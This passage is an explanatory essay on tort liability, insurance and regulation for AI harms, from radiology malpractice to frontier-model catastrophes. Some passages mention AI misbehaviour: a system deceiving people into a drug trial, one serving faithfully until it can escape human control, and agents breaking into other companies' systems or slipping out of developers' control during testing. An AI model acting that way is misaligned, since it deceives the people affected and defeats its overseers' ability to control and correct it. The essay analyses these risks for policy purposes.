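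The added legal risk of overruling a program need not discourage hospitals from buying one. Suppose radiologists working alone would miss 100 bleeds and lose 56 of the resulting lawsuits. A program flags 60 of those bleeds, and the radiologists heed 40 of the warnings. They still miss 60 bleeds, 20 that the program flagged and 40 that it didn't. If the chance of losing equals the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient, they will lose about 35 suits, 15 over the rejected warnings and 20 over the rest. The radiologists are more likely to lose a suit over a rejected warning, but fewer patients have an injury to sue over.

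*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by the same team, varied the radiologist's routine. All 282 participants read that the program had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist had dismissed the warning. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the program's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Given the size of the groups, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 points. The experiment changed both the number of readings and their order, so it can't show whether the difference came from the second reading or only from forming an opinion before seeing the program's result.

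Reading every scan twice takes time, and some radiologists will find it easier to agree with the program. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, one of the researchers, Grayson Baird, says the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong are too serious, so patients bear the anxiety and expense of further tests. Deferring to AI for this reason would be a new kind of defensive medicine.

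### Comparing a machine with a person

Courts could also judge the program itself. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, has proposed comparing a machine that harms someone with a person doing the same task. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Abbott adds that once AI is safer than people and can practically replace them, it "should set the baseline for the new standard of care". A radiologist who worked without AI could then be negligent for missing a tumour that most human colleagues would also have missed.

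Comparing AI with professionals is easiest when a machine does one job that people also do. A court could compare a self-driving car's crash rate with that of human drivers, or a diagnostic program's errors with those of careful doctors. But malpractice law judges particular acts, and a surgeon with an excellent record is still negligent if she leaves a swab inside a patient. Suppose careful doctors would miss 60 of 1,000 tumours and a program misses 40, including 10 that any competent doctor would have seen. A court that compared error rates would find no negligence, but one that judged each case would find it in ten, even though using the program meant 20 fewer missed tumours. Compensating those ten patients seems fair, and it would give the developer a reason to correct errors that doctors already know how to avoid.

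Ramakrishnan points out that an error-rate test becomes circular as a program spreads. If nearly all competent doctors use the same program to diagnose an illness, their error rate is the program's error rate, so the program always passes. The patient could still sue the doctor, but the doctor would have a strong defence wherever courts defer to peer practice, because nearly every peer would have done the same. A patient might then have no successful claim against anyone, even over an error that an earlier generation of doctors would have caught. A court could ask what doctors would have done without the program, but fewer and fewer doctors would have recent experience of working without it.

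General-purpose systems are even harder to judge, because often no person does the same job. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a whole house, malfunctions and burns the house down. A court could compare it with other AI assistants instead, but it would have to decide whether those should be systems of similar design, computing power or use, and he sees no principled way to choose.

One proposal for deciding who pays for an AI system's mistake is to treat its developer or user like an employer, who is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Ramakrishnan thinks this could excuse careless developers. Suppose a user asks whether a mushroom is edible, and the model repeats a wrong answer from a database that its developer supplied. The model may have acted reasonably in relying on the database, so the developer could escape liability even if it was careless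 in choosing it. Employers are also usually not liable for wrongs unrelated to the job, a rule that would be difficult to apply if an AI agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger in a separate conversation. So he thinks courts should ask whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing the model.

### Conduct that would be a crime in a person

Ramakrishnan still uses the human comparison as evidence against the developer. A claimant normally has to offer some evidence of carelessness before a judge will let a jury decide, and against an AI company that means experts and internal records. Under his malfunction doctrine, the claimant would only need to show that the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud) if a person did it. Breaking a clear expectation of safety could also be enough. A model that encouraged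 a user to kill himself would meet either test. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further proof of carelessness, but it would not have to.

The idea has an old precedent in negligence law, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The English court did not make him prove who had been careless, because barrels rarely fall from warehouses when people handle them properly.

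Whether a model's misconduct is equally good evidence depends on how much care reduces it. Suppose a careful developer's model encourages suicide once in 100 million conversations, a careless developer's does so once in a million, and each model has a billion conversations. The careful developer's model causes 10 incidents and the careless developer's causes 1,000, so 99 per cent of the victims have a good claim. If care only halved the rate, two-thirds of them would. The developers are best placed to know the real rates, which is a good reason to make them answer the case. Careful developers will also have many incidents of ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer about a drug, so these are much weaker evidence of carelessness.

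Legislators already use the same comparison. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar definition. Many crimes require intention, and some people doubt a machine can have it. Ramakrishnan argues that a system that pursues ends in service of its goals has intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious.

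### Building agents to follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose applying human law to AI agents before anything goes wrong. The law would place duties directly on agents and require developers to design agents for high-stakes work so that they obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to extort money for them. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical study of the proposal, says its central innovation is giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights.

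O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with government use of AI agents. A human official can refuse an illegal order, whereas an agent built only to obey would carry it out. Lawsuits afterwards are a weak safeguard because immunity rules often protect the state and its officials. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore present their proposal as an addition to the liability of developers and users.

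Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about statutes in ordinary language, and future agents could consult a lawyer in hard cases. AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that agents may not do so by default, so developers would have to train them to follow it and test whether they do.

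The proposal is clearest for prohibitions, such as the laws against fraud or breaking into computers. It would help less with negligence, because an agent would have to work out what reasonable care meant in each new situation without a court or expert witnesses. To do that, it would still need some idea of how a competent person behaves.

### The professional standard as an instruction

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic gives the model an open instruction of this kind, asking it to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its place. McNair put a similar question to Bolam's jury, but the model has to answer before acting, so hindsight can't distort its answer. The instruction also covers situations that its writers never imagined. If someone asks whether to stop taking a drug for epilepsy, the model doesn't need a rule about epilepsy. A conscientious doctor would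 know that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, and would urge the person to speak to whoever prescribed the drug.

"Conscientious" is a higher standard than the ordinary competence that satisfies the Bolam test. It is also harder to apply to a model, because a doctor can examine the patient and read the medical notes, while a model may know only what the user has typed. Many doctors would refuse to advise on so little information, but a model that always refused would be useless to people who have no doctor to ask. No established body of peers has worked under these conditions for years, so peer practice cannot settle how cautious the model should be.

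AI systems differ most from professionals in what happens after a mistake. A doctor can lose her reputation and her licence, and knows this when she decides how to treat a patient. A model has no money to pay damages and no career to protect. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law as it looks to a bad man, who cares only about avoiding penalties. Penalties can govern such a man, but they can reach a model only through its developer, which may retrain, restrict or withdraw it.

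Correcting a model can do more good than disciplining a doctor, because retraining changes every copy the developer controls, while striking off one doctor doesn't change her colleagues' habits. But every copy also shares the original mistake. A doctor who sees 4,000 patients a year and gives dangerous advice to one in 10,000 makes that mistake about once every two and a half years. A model with the same error rate and 10 million health conversations a week makes it 1,000 times a week until its developer notices and finds a correction that works.

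## When the harm cannot be undone or paid for

A developer can correct a dangerous model only if it notices the mistake in time and still controls the copies. Similarly, malpractice courts can wait until after an injury because there is usually someone left to sue and a doctor, hospital or insurer able to pay. Economic research on what happens when these conditions fail helps explain why surgeons are allowed to choose their own methods while drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine.

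### Judging later or regulating first

Kaplow's comparison of rules and open standards depends largely on how often people use the law, because lawmakers pay to write a rule only once. If a rule costs $20 million to write and saves $1 million in legal advice and court time on each case, it is worth writing when there will be more than 20 cases.

After a catastrophe caused by AI, the defendant might be unable to pay, or nobody might be left to claim. A court could then work out the standard of care too late to compensate anyone, even if waiting had seemed cheaper than writing a detailed rule for an event that might happen once or never. A profession also learns very little from rare accidents. Even in anaesthesia, reviewers needed 94 misplaced tubes to see that the usual check was unreliable.

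A rule's value depends on how often people do what it governs, whether or not anything goes wrong, so the objection to a rule is weaker than it looks. A rule about testing would apply to every frontier model, even if none ever caused a catastrophe. Even a rule that one company uses only once can be worth writing if it prevents a large enough harm.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that affect the choice between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator could. Regulation works better when the party causing the harm might be unable to pay for it or might never be sued. Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

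Liability works fairly well for medicine. Doctors know far more about their patients than a regulator does, and insurance usually covers the damages. But few injured patients sue, which is one reason to license doctors as well. Liability works less well for frontier AI. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, but even they understand the worst risks poorly. A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and the victims might not be able to show which model had caused it.

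In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation is enough by itself and that using both is generally better. For example, a regulator that can't judge each model separately could require minimum precautions from every developer. A developer that knew its own model was unusually dangerous would still have a reason to do more, because it might have to pay damages. That reason gets weaker once the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay, so the regulator's minimum has to be stricter where the possible harm is greatest.

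### A company that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models what happens when people who might cause an accident have assets worth less than the harm they could cause.

Suppose an AI company has $100 billion, and its next model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss of $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. A precaution costing $1 billion would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. Hand's formula requires the precaution because it costs less than the $5 billion society would gain.

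But the company can't lose more than it has. Even if a court would certainly find it negligent after a disaster, skipping the precaution gives it a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. That is a tenth of the price of the precaution, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. Strict liability would not help, because a careful company would still have to pay if the disaster happened, and the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only $50 million. Under a negligence rule, the threat of damages would make the precaution worthwhile only for a company with about $1 trillion to lose.

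Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Their managers don't want to kill people, and a reputation for recklessness drives away customers and staff. Ramakrishnan accepts that self-interest doesn't explain everything frontier developers do, but thinks it would be unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

The figures are also open to dispute, since nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe. If it were below 0.02 per cent, the precaution would cost more than the expected harm it prevented, and the company would be right to skip it. Above that level, a rule requiring the precaution could be worth having even if it covered only one company. With a 0.1 per cent chance, the precaution would bring a net gain of $4 billion, much more than the rule is likely to cost to write. Even if only one in four of the precautions the regulator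 required worked, the expected benefit would be $1.25 billion, still more than the cost.

### Whether negligence does better than strict liability

Ramakrishnan argues that when a disaster could bankrupt a company, it will take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and it would then keep its assets. The company's lawyers could use this argument to press managers for the safer release, which they couldn't do under strict liability.

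Economists disagree about which liability rule leads to more care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) showed that negligence leads to more care if care takes effort, but strict liability can lead to more if care costs money. A likely reason is that a company facing ruin buys safety partly with money that would otherwise go to its victims. This effect is tiny for rare disasters. With a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, it would lower the real price of a $1 billion precaution by only about $1 million.

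A bigger difficulty for Ramakrishnan's argument appears in his own more detailed example. A developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns follow from his figures:

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Most the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
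| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society would want the comprehensive regime. Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one, because its safety spending and expected damages would total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime. If a court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable, the result would be better, because the developer could spend $50 million on safety and owe no damages.

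Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. But if a court required that regime, the developer would do better financially to choose the basic one and accept the small chance of ruin. Its expected loss with no precautions is at most $100 million, so damages alone can't give it a financial reason to spend $200 million. Negligence therefore does somewhat better than strict liability here, but the developer would take less care if the court required the right amount than if it required too little.

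### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish a defendant, when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, in a way that suggests it could have done far more. In his example, a system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the larger risk it took by releasing a system that deceives people to reach its goals.

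In the example of the $100 billion company, such an award could have to be $9 billion. Suppose that skipping the precaution also brings a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident causing $100 million of harm, and that a careful company would owe nothing. The possible catastrophe already adds $100 million to the careless company's expected costs, so the smaller accident would have to add $900 million to make the $1 billion precaution worth buying. At a chance of 10 per cent, that requires a $9 billion award, of which $100 million would compensate the victims and $8.9 billion would be punishment, or $89 for every dollar of harm.

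American courts would probably not allow that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a driver it covered, leaving him exposed to a judgment much larger than his policy. The Campbells sued, and by the time the case reached the US Supreme Court, the award stood at $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The court struck down the punitive award. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. With punitive damages of nine times the compensation, the AI company would pay $1 billion after a near miss. Its total expected cost would be $200 million, so it would still skip the precaution.

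Courts can sometimes consider harm that didn't happen. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the claimant millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the case, and that potential harm means potential harm to the claimant. Most of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe would not be part of the case. The court was also concerned that defendants had no fair notice of such large awards, so a legislature could avoid some of this difficulty by fixing penalties for near misses in advance.

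Weil acknowledges that his remedy also requires near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times as large as a company could pay or insure. With only 10, they probably can't deal with the most extreme risks. In the invented example there are 100 near misses per catastrophe, so charging the company for the whole risk of a $10 trillion harm would take about $99 billion per near miss, almost all of its $100 billion. If the chance of a near miss were 1 per cent instead of 10, even the smaller award that makes the precaution worthwhile would rise from $9 billion to $90 billion.

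A company could also prevent the smaller accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. If this took $50 million, a company facing a $9 billion award would do it and still have no reason to buy the $1 billion precaution. To avoid encouraging such fixes, a court would have to ask whether the measures that would have prevented the smaller accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Even experts might not know this about a system they don't fully understand.

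### When there is no second chance

In a 2002 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument about existential risks, which could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that trial and error can't work for these risks because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Institutions that developed by managing smaller dangers might therefore be a poor guide, and people would have to foresee new kinds of threat and act before the first disaster.

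This is true of the final disaster, but not necessarily of the failures that come before it. Anaesthetists learned from incidents in which no patient was hurt, and an AI developer could do the same if smaller failures had the same causes as a catastrophe. For some dangers this is likely. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers, developers would have warning of what a stronger model could do to a power grid. Weil describes the opposite case, a system that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it can escape human control. Such a system might produce no near misses. If that is a realistic danger, neither punitive damages nor ordinary learning from accidents would work against it.

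Some researchers doubt that AI could threaten human survival, and they would regard heavy burdens imposed for that reason as wasteful. But this disagreement does little to support judging the risk afterwards. A court can correct a regulator's mistake about a small harm, but if the pessimists were right, nobody could correct a decision to wait. If they were wrong, society would lose some benefits by slowing development, but it could recover at least part of them later.

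Weil draws a similar conclusion about relying on lawsuits after catastrophes. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers, who were debating an AI safety bill, that the law should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. Weil pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, a harm for which no court could award damages. He still prefers liability for most AI risks, because he thinks developers understand their systems better than regulators do. But if smaller accidents that warn of a catastrophe turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as with new medicines.

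### Strict liability for catastrophes

Weil would pair punitive damages with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even if they took reasonable care. He thinks training and releasing frontier models belongs in the same category, because the questions courts ask in negligence cases are too narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the journey was worth the risk.

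Ramakrishnan argues that courts can ask in a negligence case whether an activity should go ahead at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid made the same point in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball had hit a woman in the street. He said that if people can't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. He thinks this defence would invite punitive damages, because the company would in effect be admitting that it released a model it knew it could not make safe.

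He also sees legal obstacles to strict liability. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to people who sell them, such as gun dealers. The latest Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and an ability that only one company's model has today may soon be common. Courts would also have trouble deciding which abilities count as dangerous. A model that can attack a power company by itself is clearly dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in computer code could be used to attack a system or to repair it.

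A legislature could settle some of these questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, proposes a bill to do so in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage. It would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the whole sum from any one of them. A developer could not use contracts to shift the cost to the smaller firms that buy access to its model.

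The bill would be most useful for disasters that a large company could pay for. A company worth $100 billion would bear the whole cost of a $20 billion disaster, and the victims would not have to find out what had gone wrong inside the company. A $10 trillion disaster would leave victims with a claim against a bankrupt company, and the company would have little more reason to take care than it has now. The bill would also leave near misses under existing law, whereas Weil's remedy depends on making companies pay heavily for them.

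Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, gives a reason to be careful about strict liability even when the company can pay. Many victims already have health insurance. If the developer also buys liability insurance that covers their medical bills, customers pay twice for the same protection, through their own premiums and through the price of the product. If strict liability prevented $30 of expected injuries per customer each year but added $50 to the price in duplicated cover and legal costs, customers would be safer but worse off overall.

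This argument is strongest for everyday injuries to people who use the product. It is weaker for catastrophes, because many of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, and a disaster large enough to bankrupt an AI company could overwhelm health insurers too. The institute's bill would cover only catastrophes, so most of Geistfeld's concern does not apply to it.

### Insuring against catastrophe

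A law could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims could claim more than the company owns. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to improve safety if insurers can see how careful their customers are, because they can charge careless ones more. If they can't, the requirement weakens the incentive to take care, since careless customers pay no more than careful ones. Requiring companies to own enough to pay for any harm may then work better, though it keeps out those with few assets. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, it would keep out every company, since none owns that much. A law that still allowed frontier AI would have to require fewer assets, leaving most of such a loss uncovered.

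Insurers are also reluctant to cover AI catastrophes. They set prices from records of past losses, which do not exist for a new technology, and one disaster could cost more than any insurer has. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which the insurance industry already uses for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a fund, and a developer would pay them interest every year. If a specified disaster happened, the fund would go towards claims and the investors would lose their money. A developer with a better safety rating would pay less interest.

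The proposal assumes that five leading developers would each pay about $10 million a year and that investors would want a return of 10 to 14 per cent. That would support an initial fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. Even $5 billion is only 0.05 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. The payments are also too small to encourage expensive precautions, because a company won't spend $1 billion on safety to reduce a $10 million bill. They could still encourage cheaper ones, and investors would have a reason to demand audits. If nobody bought the bonds at a reasonable price, that would suggest the risk was higher than regulators or developers had assumed.

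Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical, arguing that experience in cybersecurity shows the limits of using liability and insurance to make AI safe. Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades, but attackers keep changing their methods, so records of past losses quickly go out of date. Insurers have also often relied on questionnaires that customers fill in, which is close to Shavell's case of an insurer that can't see how much care its customers take. Judging the safety of a frontier model could be even harder, because no insurer has decades of experience with one.

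Cristian Trout, who argued in 2024 for compulsory insurance, prefers nuclear power as a model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and also promise to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than its insurance covers. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps operators' liability at that amount. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Since insurers would then have their own money at stake, he expects them to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation.

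Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he wants to prevent the harm, and he thinks a limit on liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. A limit matters less if the company couldn't have paid more anyway. The shared fund may be the more useful part of the model. If each of five AI developers had to help pay for the others' disasters, each would have a financial reason to care how the others tested their models. But five companies with $100 billion each could pay only 5 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, so the financial threat would still be far smaller than the harm.

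### Releases that nobody can recall

Some decisions are hard to judge afterwards because nobody can reverse them. A developer that keeps a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, on its own computers can monitor how people use the model, repair it or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run them privately and train away the safeguards. A court could order the developer to stop offering the download, but it couldn't recover copies from thousands of computers around the world.

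Because published weights cannot be recalled, it can be worth waiting even when a release would probably be harmless. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability that researchers would discover within six months. If the developer had kept the weights, it could withdraw the model after $100 million of harm, but if it had published them, the harm would reach $20 billion. Publishing immediately therefore adds about $1 billion of expected harm. If waiting six months would cost the public $500 million in lost benefits, the developer should wait. If the chance were 2 per cent, publishing would add only about $400 million of expected harm, so the developer should publish now. A test during those six months would be valuable because its result could still change the decision.

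Ramakrishnan describes the benefits that could be lost if a cautious rule stopped developers from publishing model weights. Publication lets independent researchers study the model, lets users keep their data private, and keeps a few companies from controlling the whole market. If a model can find security flaws, defenders can also use it to repair their systems before criminals attack. When many similar models are already available, keeping one more private prevents less harm.

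Liability currently gives developers a poor incentive in this situation, because publishing a model's weights can carry less legal risk for them than running the model on their own computers, even though it is more dangerous. A developer that runs the model itself keeps records of what users ask it to do. If criminals use published weights for an attack, victims may be unable to show which model they used. Ramakrishnan notes that a negligence rule at least discourages publishing in such cases, because a jury could blame the company for choosing the riskier release without good reason.

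The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by published weights, or by models adapted from them, for five years after release. That would give developers more reason to delay release, but victims would still have to show which model caused the harm, and copies of the weights would still exist after the five years ended. Weil describes another effect that liability can't address. A developer that publishes a strong model may help its competitors catch up, and the leading companies may respond by releasing new models too quickly. If one of those models caused a disaster, nobody could reasonably sue the company that published the first one.

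### Reasons not to look, and reasons to gamble

Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism of liability is that it can make the danger worse by giving developers a reason not to look for risks. If a company's records show that it knew of a danger, a court may add punitive damages. Strict liability would not remove this problem, because proof that the company knew would still improve a claimant's chance of punitive damages.

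Cybersecurity offers some evidence for this. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that after a company is hacked, lawyers often control the investigation and may tell the investigators not to write a full report in case a legal opponent obtains it. This reduces the company's legal risk, but its own engineers and other companies learn less from the attack.

Large awards for near misses would give companies more reason to hide them. If only one in ten came to light, the $9 billion award needed to change the $100 billion company's decision would have to rise to $90 billion, which would make hiding near misses even more attractive. Weil's remedy would therefore need a separate duty to report incidents, with penalties for hiding them.

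Ramakrishnan suggests some penalties of this kind. A legislature could impose extra damages when a company that harmed someone had not tried to discover the harm, had not disclosed it, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the legislature could also make the company's directors and senior managers pay personally. They could never pay for the whole disaster, but the threat of losing their own money might influence them more than the bankruptcy of a company they could leave. He also proposes penalising a developer that caused a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer already used, if the precaution might have prevented it. A single more careful competitor could then be enough to condemn a developer, even though the support of a single competitor might clear it under the Bolam test.

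A company that has already caused a disaster may also have a reason to take bigger risks. Suppose the $100 billion company expects a court to order it to pay $150 billion in three years. If it continues safely, the victims will take everything it has, leaving its shareholders with nothing. If it rushes out a more powerful system, it might have a 20 per cent chance of becoming worth $300 billion and an 80 per cent chance of becoming worthless. The gamble would lower the company's average value from $100 billion to $60 billion and put more people in danger. But its shareholders would prefer it, because they would have a 20 per cent chance of keeping $150 billion after paying the victims, which is worth $30 billion on average.

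Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI company in financial trouble could do it by racing even faster to build systems more capable than people. He thinks negligence law may reduce the temptation, because further recklessness could turn the jury in the first case against the company. A court or bankruptcy judge could also restrict what the company does in the meantime, but would need to know which of its projects are dangerous.

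These problems have changed Ramakrishnan's mind about regulation. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, which includes negligence law, was the best way to regulate AI. He wrote that detailed government rules might be premature because people knew little about AI safety and highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 he says people still know little, but that such abilities are now emerging. He cites Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

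He still prefers negligence to strict liability and wants courts to develop it, but he no longer thinks it can be the main protection against the worst harms. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent people the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. This fits Shavell's earlier analysis. Lack of knowledge was a good reason to rely on liability while companies could pay for the possible harms, but it became a weaker reason as larger harms became plausible.

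## Applying a standard of care before any harm

A developer's work can be checked before an accident against either a detailed rulebook or the kind of open standard that a court uses afterwards, because the choice between rules and open standards is separate from the choice of when to apply them. A speed limit is a rule, and police enforce it after a driver has broken it. American medical research applies an open standard in advance. Before a federally funded study on people can begin, a review board must find that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Federal regulations do not define "reasonable" for each kind of study, so the board decides case by case. The board must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution.

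Reviewers could judge a frontier developer's training plan, a worrying test result or a near miss in the same way. Before one of the tests in which models entered other companies' systems, they could have asked whether a competent security tester would start without confirming that the test computers had no route to the internet. No outcome would have biased their answer. But they might have made the opposite mistake of dismissing a danger because it had not yet caused harm, as the students at the drawbridge planning meeting did.

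### Promises and incident reports

The mildest form of advance judgment is for a developer to write its own safety commitments and judge whether it has met them. California made these commitments binding with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains. The attorney general can seek penalties if they don't comply. But each developer chooses its own commitments, so a vague framework is hard to violate.

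Incident reports give a state official something to judge. SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The definition of an incident is the weak point, because SB 53 counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into a company and hurts nobody falls outside that category. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company has disclosed publicly.

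In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a panel of experts how to strengthen California's AI laws. One idea was to make loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack reportable, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. In November, the panel recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

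A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for incidents, just as liability can. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have sent reports of near misses to NASA, which can't punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. California is suing an AI developer, which might make it hard for the state to offer developers similar terms.

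### Who chooses the auditor

An independent audit gives the judgment to someone outside the company. Illinois's SB 315, as the legislature passed it in May 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. But much of the law requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass an honest audit.

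Auditors also have reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reported. Ramakrishnan adds that evaluators who used to work for the leading developers probably still own shares or options in them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), provides good experimental evidence on this problem from another industry, pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report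 a reading as within the limit when it was not, and their factories then polluted less.

This supports the California panel's suggestion that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors. The improvement might be smaller for AI, though, because leniency is harder to prove. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

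### How California's SB 813 changed

An early version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

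The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave an example of what this could mean. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and that developers would do just enough to keep their certificates. The certificate would have protected a defendant better than the Bolam test protects a doctor, since a judge could not have rejected the certifier's reasoning as illogical.

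In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could overcome this with contrary evidence. Other companies that used the model would get no protection. The change removed most of the certificate's legal value, because a person who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would have mattered mainly where direct evidence was thin, for example if a family relied only on the model's shocking behaviour. It would have made little difference in a strict liability claim, where care is not the issue.

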